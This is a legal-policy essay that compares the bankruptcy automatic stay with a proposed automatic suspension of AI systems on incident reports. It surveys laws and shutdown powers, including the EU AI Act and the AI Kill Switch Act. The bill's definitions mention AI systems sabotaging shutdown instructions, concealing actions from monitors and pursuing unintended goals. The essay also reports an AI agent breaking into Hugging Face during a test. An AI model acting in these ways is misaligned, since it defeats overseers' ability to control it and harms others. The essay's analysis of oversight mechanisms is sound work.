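# Automatic suspension of AI systems on an incident report: what the bankruptcy stay can and cannot teach

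## How the bankruptcy automatic stay works

The automatic stay is a rule of United States bankruptcy law, set out in section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code. When a person or company files for bankruptcy, the filing itself stops most creditors from collecting what the filer owes them. No judge has to approve the stay, and a creditor who wants to keep collecting must ask the bankruptcy court for permission. Congress passed the rule in 1978 and has amended it many times since.

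An automatic suspension would apply the same idea to artificial intelligence. A formal report that an AI system had caused harm would halt the system at once, and the company running it would need permission to restart it. The bankruptcy stay shows that a legal system can let a filing bind people before they have been heard. But the stay does this for particular parties and a particular purpose, and both would be different for an AI incident report.

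### A filing at 9:00, a sale at 10:00

Suppose a company owns a warehouse worth $1 million. It owes a bank $800,000 on a mortgage over the warehouse, and it owes its suppliers $300,000 for goods. The company has fallen behind on the mortgage, the bank has won a foreclosure judgment, and the warehouse is to be auctioned at 10:00 a.m. At 9:00 the company's lawyer files a petition, the document that opens a bankruptcy case. The auction now cannot lawfully go ahead, even though no judge has seen the petition and the bank may not know about it.

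In the terms of the U.S. Courts' *Bankruptcy Basics Glossary*, the company is now the debtor. The bank is a secured creditor because it holds a lien, which is a right to take and sell particular property if the debt goes unpaid. The suppliers are unsecured creditors, who have no lien and rely only on the company's ability to pay. The company's equity in the warehouse is $200,000, the value left after subtracting the mortgage. The petition also creates the estate, which includes every interest the debtor has in property at that moment, including its interest in the warehouse. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Wyoming, in *What happens when a bankruptcy petition is filed*, describes the estate as the temporary legal owner of the debtor's property and says the stay begins the moment the petition is filed.

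A few minutes can determine whether the stay applies to a sale. Judge Richard Fehling's *Statement Supporting July 1. 2011 Order Annulling Automatic Stay* (2011) concerned a debtor who filed at 9:50 a.m., when a sheriff's sale was due to begin at 10:00. He later annulled the stay, which means the law treats it as never having applied, so filing before a sale does not always protect the debtor. In *In re Allen Rey* (2019), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York let a foreclosure sale stand because it had ended at about 2:10 p.m. and the owner's petition arrived at 2:53. The time of filing can also be disputed. *In Re Domaleczny* discussed an earlier case in which the debtors handed the clerk a corrected petition one minute before the sale, and the clerk stamped it two minutes after.

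In *In Re Scott*, an Alabama lender foreclosed on a couple's home thirteen days after they had filed for bankruptcy, before it had received any notice of the case. Under the court's rule, acts that violate the stay are void whether or not the creditor knew of the filing.

### What stops, and for how long

The text of § 362(a) in GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* covers eight kinds of act:

1. starting or continuing a lawsuit or other proceeding against the debtor that someone began, or could have begun, before the filing, or that seeks to recover a claim from before the filing;
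2. enforcing an earlier judgment against the debtor or the estate's property;
3. taking possession or control of the estate's property;
4. creating, perfecting or enforcing a lien on the estate's property (to perfect a lien is to take the formal steps, such as registration, that make it good against other claimants);
5. doing the same to the debtor's own property, where the lien secures a claim from before the filing;
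6. any other act to collect, assess or recover a claim from before the filing;
7. setoff, where a creditor who also owes the debtor money cancels one debt against the other;
8. starting or continuing certain cases about the debtor's taxes in the United States Tax Court.

The 10:00 auction would enforce both a judgment and a lien, so the stay bars it twice over.

On January 18, 2027, the list gains a ninth act, the redemption of payment stablecoins (digital tokens that their issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum of money) from a bankrupt issuer's reserves. Congress added it in the GENIUS Act of July 2025. According to the notes to § 362 on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, the change takes effect 18 months after enactment, or 120 days after the federal regulators' final rules if that comes sooner. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) dates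 the banking regulator's final rule to October 2026, so the 18-month date applies.

The stay also has many exceptions. Criminal prosecutions continue, as do child custody cases and government actions to enforce police and regulatory powers.

If nobody asks for relief from it, the stay in an ordinary company case has no fixed end date. It covers the estate's property for as long as that property stays in the estate. Against other acts, it lasts until the court closes the case, dismisses it, or grants or denies a discharge (the release from old debts), whichever happens first. A company reorganizing under chapter 11, which most businesses use when they hope to survive, generally gets its discharge when the court confirms its plan for paying creditors. According to U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, a case may continue for many years unless the court or a party pushes it along. A rule that copied only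 this much of § 362 would create a halt with no natural end, so the rest of the section matters because it gives creditors ways out.

### Relief, and who has to prove what

The stay has four features that a rule for AI systems might copy. It takes effect immediately, and nobody checks beforehand whether the debtor deserves the protection. On request, and after notice and a hearing, the court must grant relief from the stay if a statutory ground exists, and may do so by ending, annulling, modifying or conditioning it. The stay comes with adequate protection, meaning payments, liens or other safeguards that keep a restrained creditor's interest in property from losing value during the wait. Finally, it is weaker for individuals who file again soon after a court has dismissed an earlier case. After two dismissals within a year, a new petition generally brings no stay unless the court orders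 one.

A creditor who wants relief from the stay has to go to court and ask for it. But under § 362(g), the party asking for relief carries the burden of proof only on the debtor's equity in the property. The party opposing relief, normally the debtor, carries it on every other issue. Short accounts get this feature wrong more often than any other, usually by saying that the stay puts the burden on the creditor.

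The House drafters explained this by comparing the stay to an ordinary injunction, a court order that forbids someone to act. In their comparison, filing the petition is like a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a court can issue before a full hearing. The later hearings on relief are like the hearings at which a court decides whether to keep an injunction in place. The person who wants an injunction ordinarily has to bring the matter before a judge, but under the stay the person restrained has to do so. "The difference does not, however, shift the burden of proof," the drafters wrote in the report that CustomsMobile reproduces. The debtor, as the one who wants the restraint, for the most part still has to justify it.

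The warehouse shows how the burden of proof is split. One ground for relief from the stay is that the debtor has no equity in the property and does not need it for an effective reorganization. The warehouse is worth $1 million and the mortgage is $800,000, so the company has equity and the bank cannot get relief on this ground. If the warehouse were worth only $700,000, the bank could prove that there was no equity, and the company would then have to prove that it needed the building to reorganize. Another ground is "cause", which includes a lack of adequate protection. If the bank complains that the building is losing value, the company has to prove that the bank's interest is adequately protected.

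The law firm Barclay Damon notes in *Stay Away From the Debtor* (2024) that, in practice, creditors often assert in their motions that every ground for relief exists, including those on which the debtor has the burden of proof. This may be one source of the simplified version.

### The same rule for an AI system

In the AI proposal, the filing is an incident report, a formal notice that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, harm. When a qualifying report arrives, the system must stop acting at once, before any official or court has judged whether the report is true. The operator (the company or body that uses the system) can then seek relief, meaning a decision that ends the halt, narrows it or attaches conditions. This automatic suspension differs from an order-based halt, which begins only when an official or court orders it, and from a hearing-first rule, under which the system keeps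 running until someone has heard both sides.

Suppose an AI agent decides on and sends payments for businesses. It makes 20,000 payments a day averaging $500, or $10 million a day. At 9:00 someone files a report that it is sending money to the wrong accounts. If the report is true, the agent misdirects 4% of the money. That is $400,000 a day, or nearly $17,000 between 9:00 and 10:00 if payments are spread evenly over the day. Halting the agent costs the businesses $60,000 a day, or $2,500 for the same hour, even if the report is false.

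The timing matches the warehouse case. The parties do not.

| | Automatic stay | Automatic suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Usually the debtor | Possibly an outsider, such as a payee who never got the money |
| Whom the filing restrains | Creditors | The operator, whose system must stop |
| Whom it protects | The debtor, and creditors as a group | People whom the system might harm |
| Who must ask for relief | A creditor | The operator |
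| Who opposes relief | Usually the debtor | The filer, or a regulator |

A bankruptcy petition does not protect property in which the filer has no stake. In *In re Mark Fraser* (2026), a man filed for bankruptcy on April 13, 2026, two days before a foreclosure sale of a house on Long Island. The bank knew of his petition and sold the house anyway. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of New York found no violation of the stay because Fraser had not borrowed the money, had not shown that he owned any part of the house, and did not live there. In *City of Chicago, Illinois v. Robbin L. Fulton*, Justice Alito (2021) described the stay as protecting the debtor's interests, and a stranger to the debt and the property has no such interests. Reports that trigger an automatic suspension of an AI system, however, might normally come from people unconnected to the system.

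Bankruptcy has one procedure that outsiders can start, the involuntary petition, which creditors who meet certain requirements can file against a debtor. This petition also triggers the stay, but the stay still restrains the creditors, including the ones who filed. They cannot use it to stop the debtor from doing business.

A chapter 11 company usually keeps control of its assets, continues trading and pays its ordinary running expenses while the stay holds off old debts. The Senate drafters called this "a breathing spell from his creditors". A suspended payments agent, by contrast, stops working, which disrupts users who may have had no part in the dispute.

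Getting a stay also burdens the debtor. A chapter 11 filing costs $1,167 plus an administrative fee of $571. The debtor must list its assets and debts, answer creditors' questions under oath and, in most cases, pay a quarterly fee for supervision. These burdens discourage casual filing, though they plainly don't prevent all strategic filing. Before Fraser's petition, a woman who had acquired the same house had filed five petitions, three of which stopped foreclosure sales a day or two away. An outsider who reports somebody else's AI system would bear no comparable burden unless the rule imposed one, so the case for letting an unchecked filing take effect is weaker for AI incident reports than for bankruptcy petitions.

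In one respect, the proposal looks more like an exception to the stay than the stay itself. Section 362(b)(4) lets government bodies keep enforcing their regulatory powers against a bankrupt company so that they can protect public health and safety, according to Congress's notes. An automatic suspension would also restrain a business for the safety of other people. The stay can therefore be a model for the suspension's procedure, but not its justification.

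Under a word-for-word copy of § 362(g), the operator would have to ask for relief, but the filer or regulator opposing it would have to prove nearly everything. The proposal that the operator may resume on showing cause instead makes the operator prove its case. In bankruptcy, the party with most of the burden is usually also the one who knows the facts, since a debtor has its own books. Here, the operator of the payments agent has the transaction logs, while the person who filed the report may have seen only a single missing payment. The proposal departs from the wording of § 362(g), but it keeps the burden on the better-informed party, which is a reason to prefer it.

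## How running AI systems are stopped today

When an AI system causes harm, usually nobody stops it. The main evidence for this is *The Law of Stop* (2026) by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University. Perez studied about 1,400 reported incidents to find out what, if anything, had halted each system. He also read forty laws, standards and company policies on AI to see which provide for a halt.

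### What the incident record shows

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms in which an AI system played a necessary part. Perez took the May 2026 version, set aside 80 incidents for developing his coding rules, and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model coded every incident without seeing the other's answers. Perez decided some of the disagreements himself and settled the rest by rules he had fixed beforehand. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

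In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, something did:

- a company withdrew or suspended its own system (76);
- a government agency ordered a halt (58);
- a court ordered one (41);
- a platform or cloud provider cut the system off (34);
- a cut-off inside the system fired while it was running (32).

The literal kill switch was therefore the rarest of the five. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Apart from the 32 built-in cut-offs, all of these halts required a decision by a person or an institution.

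Perez's definition of a stop excludes some shutdowns. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop because the harm was already over. Yet he counted Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018. The distinction is hard to draw, and it matters for this proposal because an automatic suspension would nearly always come after the first harm and would be useful mainly for preventing the next one. Some of the 972 incidents may have ended in the kind of halt that such a rule would produce.

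The database also contains only publicly reported incidents. If an operator notices a fault and quietly switches its system off before anyone gets hurt, the case is unlikely to appear. The 80% figure covers only publicized failures, and the rate for all failures could well be lower.

### Missing authority and missing technology

For each incident, Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system. He found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In another 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use. In the remaining 126, the technology to stop the system was missing.

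One of the 506 concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew and challenged it in court, but neither those courts nor any other body halted it.

An automatic suspension is a legal device, but it would probably help in far fewer than the 506 cases classed as legal gaps. Under Perez's rules, harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, always counts as a legal gap, because the main thing missing is a duty to take the content down. Halting an image generator does not remove copies already in circulation. This rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 cases, and in at least one model's explanation for 404. Excluding these cases leaves between 102 and 257, depending on which count is used. That range is rough, because in some of the excluded cases the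 operator's own system was producing the content and a halt would have helped.

The 340 unused stops point the other way. If an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might call that stop available, and another might say that the authority to require it was missing. The two models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents, and where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available. A rule requiring operators to halt their systems when an incident is reported would reach many of these cases too, because the operator was able to stop the system but was not obliged to.

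The balance between law and technology also depends heavily on the kind of harm and the kind of system. Perez breaks down the 632 cases as follows.

| | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **By system** | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
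| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little human supervision. For these systems the pattern reverses, and technical gaps outnumber legal ones 30 to 5.

The reason is mostly that the agentic systems in the database are machines that move. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles and 8 involve robots. A biased scoring program does its damage over months, which leaves time to switch it off if somebody has the power to require it, but a car can hit a truck within seconds. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Only better hazard detection could have stopped the car in time, though a legal power to halt the system after the first crash might still prevent a second.

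The payments agent falls between the two patterns because it is agentic but its harm is economic, growing by $400,000 a day. The closest cases in the data are agentic systems whose harm was not physical. Only 11 of the 632 cases fit that description, of which 3 were legal gaps and 8 were technical. Eleven cases are too few to support firm conclusions, but they are a reason for a drafter to check that the operator can halt its agent, which may be running in several places at once, before relying on a rule that orders the operator to do so.

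The coding is more reliable on what stopped the system than on whether a stop was feasible. Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed on the first question in 80% of incidents and on the second in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa runs low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also reread 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly from the harder ones, and changed the coding of five.

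The finding that most systems kept running holds despite all this. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop. The split between law and technology is less certain. Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it, and if he had coded the disputed platform-content cases as technical, the legal share would have dropped from 80% to 68%. The reversal depends on how autonomous a system was, which was among the judgments the models agreed on least.

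### Who can order a halt

Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding stop requirement. Perez counts three kinds: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in the ability to halt. The seven are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four mostly apply to a service or its use. In California, for example, a developer must revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made.

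The count excludes laws about particular activities, such as vehicle codes, though regulators have used such laws to stop AI systems. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless-testing permit of the car company Pony.ai in 2021, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight-control software contributed to two crashes. The count of seven in forty may therefore understate how easily an AI system in a regulated industry can be stopped. For example, the survey would not include any power a banking supervisor had over the operator of the payments agent.

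Article 26(5) of the AI Act is the closest thing in EU law to an automatic suspension. It applies to operators of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An operator must suspend its use of such a system, without waiting for an official order, once it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may present a risk. It must also tell the developer or distributor and the national authority.

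But the operator judges for itself whether it has such a reason. Perez points out that the developer writes the instructions, and that the article gives the operator no independent way to find the risks that remain when it follows them. If a supplier complained that a payment had never arrived, the operator of the payments agent might suspect a fault in the system, or it might suspect a mistyped account number and keep the system running. The Act does not specify when an operator may restart a system it has suspended.

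Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can bring them to a halt "in a safe state". Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act a few days earlier. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III for stand-alone systems. Another firm, VdA, gives August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. Articles 14, 20 and 26 are all in Chapter III. For now, the AI Act does not oblige an operator to suspend a high-risk system it believes is dangerous. An agent that only sends payments may not count as high-risk anyway, since the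 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) mentions credit assessment among the deferred uses but not payments.

The public authorities' powers are in a different chapter and have applied since August 2, 2026. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, evaluates a system that seems to present a risk. If the system breaches the Act, the authority tells the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority must impose restrictions itself. These can apply to a system already in use, because the Act defines a recall to include disabling the system. Once the EU has found a national measure justified, Article 81 requires every other member state to restrict the system too.

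Article 82 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Article 83 covers formal failures, such as missing technical documents. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

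Over fifteen working days, or about three weeks, the payments agent would misdirect another $8.4 million, on top of its losses during the evaluation. The Act sets no deadline for that evaluation. The amendment may also have weakened Article 79, because a system cannot breach duties that do not yet apply.

**Korea.** The older of the two Korean laws, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" when it is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The developer, operator or service provider that receives the request must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

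On paper this is fast, because the agency does not have to hold a hearing first. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, and no single agency is responsible for using it. Perez doubts that the power could work in an emergency. It would not help with the payments agent anyway, because misdirected money does not normally threaten anyone's life or body.

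Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaching its safety duties, but only after an investigation. An outside complaint can prompt the investigation but cannot itself halt anything.

Under Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, a serious incident itself obliges an AI system's developer and supplier to promptly repair, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and to notify the authorities. Operators and users must record and report the incident. The authorities can also require a temporary suspension when they consider it necessary.

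Perez regards this as the most complete assignment of duties to stop AI systems in any national law he read. It is not an automatic suspension, because a company can choose to repair the system while it keeps running, and someone has to decide whether the incident was serious.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal law provides for halting a running AI system. California and New York have enacted laws that require critical incidents to be reported, but these laws give the recipient no power to act on a report. In June 2026, the federal government used export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

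The leading proposal is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
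- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Even if the payments agent were covered, it would take 250 days to misdirect $100 million. The Secretary could act sooner only if sending money to the wrong accounts counted as a loss of control or one of the other events.

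Once an incident qualifies, the Secretary may order proportionate action, which could mean stopping the model from producing output, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, or shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and its operating data, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the Secretary would then have to verify. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

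The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't answer in that time, the request is refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

If the payments agent's operator used its full 48 hours and the Secretary took all five days, the first answer would come after a week, and by then the halt would have cost users $420,000. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting, as Perez also notes.

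Once the order takes effect, the halt under H.R. 9917 would work much like the bankruptcy stay, because the restraint holds while the restrained party asks for relief. But the halt would begin only with an order, and a company would have up to 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it. At the payments agent's rate of loss, losses would reach $6 million over those 15 days, before the company had to tell the Secretary anything.

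The bill may also fail to cover the event that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and that the break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

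At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, with no further action reported by early December. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress does not, the bill lapses in January 2027 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, has stalled. Kennedy asked the Senate in September to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul did, according to Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026).

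### Can a report halt a system by itself?

None of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed lets a report halt an AI system without somebody first deciding that it should stop, and H.R. 9917 would not do so either. Under the EU act, anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules may complain to the national authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. Perez did not cover every country and left out laws on particular industries, so a rule of this kind may exist somewhere, but not in the main AI statutes.

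California's PAUSE Act, a bill on companion chatbots that did not become law, would have come close to an automatic suspension. If a user gave two credible signs of being in crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the second sign. As with the bankruptcy stay, the halt would have come before the judgment. But it would have stopped only one conversation and left the system running for everyone else, and the moderator would have worked for the operator or acted as its agent.

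The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, gives legal force to a private person's notice. Someone who appears in an intimate image published without their consent can ask a platform to remove it without getting a court order, and the platform must do so within 48 hours of a valid request. The request applies only to the image and known copies of it, not to any AI system that may have made it.

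Perez's own proposals also require a decision before a reported system is halted. If an operator provided credible evidence, the EU authorities would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. This is a hearing-first rule with a deadline, so the payments agent would keep sending money until the deadline.

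## What the halt protects when there are no creditors

No major AI law halts a system over an incident report before someone has reviewed the report, so anyone drafting such a rule has to explain why the halt should come before the review. Bankruptcy lawyers have two explanations for the stay, but both assume that creditors are pursuing a debtor, and few AI incidents involve anything similar.

### Why a bankruptcy filing stops everyone at once

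Bruce Markell recounts in *Relics Remembered* that the Bankruptcy Act of 1898 originally required a separate court order for each stay. In equity receiverships, a court-run procedure for insolvent companies, judges routinely issued broad stay orders. Later rules of procedure made the bankruptcy stay automatic, and Congress moved it into the statute in 1978. When judges sign much the same order in every case, removing them from the first step saves time with little loss of accuracy.

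In 1982 the law professor Thomas Jackson gave the best-known explanation of why a failing company needs such an order. He suggested that bankruptcy law is best understood as a bargain that creditors would have struck among themselves in advance. The premise, as Barry Adler puts it in *The Creditors' Bargain Revisited* (2018), is that creditors as a group prefer a collective process to a race for the assets, particularly when the race may destroy a business that could have survived.

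If the warehouse company's warehouse sells for just enough to pay off the bank, the remaining creditors are ten suppliers, each owed $30,000. The company's machines, stock and customer list are worth $240,000 to a buyer who keeps the business running, but only $120,000 if the suppliers seize and sell them piece by piece. Each supplier gets $24,000 if all ten wait, but if they race, the fastest four get their full $30,000 and the other six get nothing.

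Each supplier therefore has a reason to grab first, although the race costs the ten of them $120,000 in total. Before knowing who would be fastest, all ten would do better to agree that everyone must wait, and the stay enforces that agreement. It has to start at once, because a supplier who hears that a judge is considering a stay will rush to seize what it can before the hearing.

Lawyers knew about this "grab race" before Jackson. According to *Bankruptcy's Uneasy Shift to a Contract Paradigm*, the new element was the contract, the idea that the law should handle the race in whatever way the creditors would have agreed to.

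The 1978 law's drafters emphasized giving the debtor a breathing spell to work out a repayment or reorganization plan. The House report, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, describes the stay's purpose as "debtor protection from his creditors". On this view, the stay would be worth having even if the debtor had only one creditor, who would have no others to race for the debtor's assets.

Courts tend to accept both accounts. The Supreme Court wrote in *Fulton* that the stay protects the debtor and also stops individual creditors from pursuing their own interests at the expense of the rest. Scholars still disagree. *A Structured Renegotiation Theory of Corporate Bankruptcy* describes Jackson's bargain as the prevailing view and argues that it is mistaken. The rival theory, as its name suggests, is about renegotiation, which also requires creditors.

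### No pool and no race

If the report against the payments agent is true, about 800 payments a day go astray, averaging $500 each. As long as the operator can pay its debts, the people waiting for that money are not competing with each other, because one payee's complaint doesn't reduce what another can recover and nobody can seize part of the agent by suing first.

The people missing money here may hardly act at all, whereas creditors in a bankruptcy move so fast to collect that the law has to hold them back. These people are scattered, they probably don't know about each other, and many will blame a mistyped account number. Hiring a lawyer would cost most of them more than the $500 they are missing, so each has a reason to leave the matter to somebody else.

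A halt that any user could trigger by filing a report would make up for the lawsuits that nobody brings. That is a respectable reason for a halt, but it differs from Jackson's reason for the stay, which takes a remedy away from individuals for the good of the group. An automatic suspension would let one individual act for the whole group, so one person's mistake would bind everybody who uses the system.

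The breathing-space account fits even less well. A debtor files to escape financial pressure, while the suspension would put financial pressure on an operator that may not have asked for it. A pause gives the operator's engineers time to look for the fault, but they could have taken that time without a law. The breathing space goes to the people whose payments would have gone missing next.

Adler also describes a long debate over whether creditors need bankruptcy law at all, since they might arrange a collective process by contract. The businesses that use the payments agent could likewise insist on a clause requiring the operator to stop it whenever one of them reports a fault, but the payees have no contract with the operator in which to demand one. A mandatory halt would therefore help these outsiders most, which bears on the later question of who may file.

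### Injured people as creditors

The analogy still partly holds. Payees who lost money, businesses that had to pay a supplier twice, and insurers that covered either of them will have claims against the operator. Its assets and insurance then form a pool that may run out.

Suppose the operator could pay out $6 million at most. If claims grow by $400,000 a day, they reach that amount in 15 days. After that, every new claim reduces what earlier victims can recover, and by day 30 the claims total $12 million and everyone gets 50 cents on the dollar. A halt on day 15 would protect the people already hurt as well as those who would have been hurt next. Letting the system run would reduce what claimants recover, roughly as the race among creditors to collect does in bankruptcy.

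This argument works only when losses come close to what the operator can pay, so it supports halting a thinly funded start-up's system better than a large bank's. The halt also cuts off revenue that might have paid the claims. Once the operator is insolvent, bankruptcy law already provides a procedure for its creditors, including a stay.

Speed is the better argument for the halt. In bankruptcy, the race among creditors makes it expensive to wait for a hearing, because anything a creditor sells at 10:00 is gone by the time the judge sits that afternoon. The same reasoning applies to losses that don't come from a race. Waiting is also expensive when an agent misdirects nearly $17,000 an hour, and a drafter can defend a halt before any hearing on that ground alone.

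A mistaken bankruptcy stay usually does little harm. A petition triggers the stay whether or not anyone has done anything wrong, and the creditors it restrains mostly lose time. Halting an AI system on an incident report is riskier, because the report may be false and the system's users lose a service. Even when a quick response is needed, whether it should be a halt depends on how likely the report is to be true, and on how bad it would be to halt the system wrongly or to leave it running when it should be halted.

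### Harm that nobody can undo

Delay usually costs a creditor only money, so a payment can make up for it. In *Timbers*, according to the appeals opinion on Justia, a lender argued that without the stay it would foreclose, sell the property and reinvest the proceeds at the market rate. An expert put the property's liquidation value at $2.65 million, so at an interest rate of, say, 6%, each month of delay would cost the lender $13,250. Whether bankruptcy law should compensate that loss is a separate question. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Utah noted that the legislative history of adequate protection dealt with falls in the collateral's value and did not discuss the value of money.

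Delay is worse when it keeps people from something they use. George Peake, one of the debtors in *Fulton*, drove 45 miles each day from Chicago to his job in Joliet. The city impounded his car, which was worth about $4,300, over unpaid tickets. He filed for bankruptcy hoping to get it back, but the city kept it for months. The Supreme Court held that merely keeping the car did not violate the provision at issue. Justice Sotomayor agreed, but added that the city had jeopardized Peake's ability to pay all his creditors, including the city itself. Halting an AI system is more like taking Peake's car than making a lender wait, because it takes away something people use.

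Irreversible harm is harm that neither money nor a later correction can undo, and it can occur whether the payments agent is running or halted. While the agent is running, it may send money to a stranger. The bank may be able to recall the payment if somebody notices quickly, but not after the stranger has emptied the account and disappeared. While the agent is halted, a small firm may miss its payroll, lose its staff and close, and restarting the agent will not reopen the firm.

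Perez illustrates both mistakes with the red stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason is also dangerous, because the sudden stop can injure people on the steps.

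The June 2026 halt of Anthropic's two models also affected people outside the dispute. The government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals. Perez reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who had special access to one of them. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1. If a defender had missed an attack in the meantime, restoring the model would not have undone the damage.

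Judges face the same problem when somebody asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a party until trial. In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) argues that the injunction's main use is to stop a party from doing something that would limit what the court could later order, such as tearing down a disputed house or disclosing a trade secret. For that purpose, he would have judges count only the losses, on both sides, that the final judgment could not repair.

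### When a halt is worth its cost

The comparison needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the report is true;
- H, the harm the system does each day if it is;
- r, the share of that harm that the victims can recover later;
- C, the cost of halting the system for a day.

If the system runs for another day, the expected lasting loss is p × H × (1 − r). If it stops, its users lose C whether or not the report is true. So the halt is worth having when

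**p × H × (1 − r) > C.**

Dividing both sides by H × (1 − r) gives the lowest value of p that justifies a halt. For the payments agent, H is $400,000 and C is $60,000. If nothing is recoverable, the halt is justified when p is above 60,000 ÷ 400,000, or 15%. If the victims can recover 80%, the lasting harm falls to $80,000 a day, and p has to be above 75%. A report that can justify a halt when the money becomes unrecoverable within minutes may therefore not justify one when banks can recover most of it.

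The formula resembles one that American judges already know. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed that a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction should choose the course that risks the smaller irreparable loss. In his example, a poor plaintiff claims an extra $20 a month in welfare, which is worth $32 to him because he could buy food in bulk. The trial is five months away, so a wrong decision would lose either the plaintiff $160 or the welfare agency $100, and neither could get the money back afterwards. The plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning. The expected loss is $64 (40% of $160) if the judge refuses the payments and $60 (60% of $100) if the judge orders them, so the judge should order them.

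Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote this as a formula. A judge should grant the injunction if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the plaintiff's irreparable harm if the judge refuses, and Hd is the defendant's irreparable harm if the judge grants it. Posner said the formula summarized the usual factors and was not a new legal standard.

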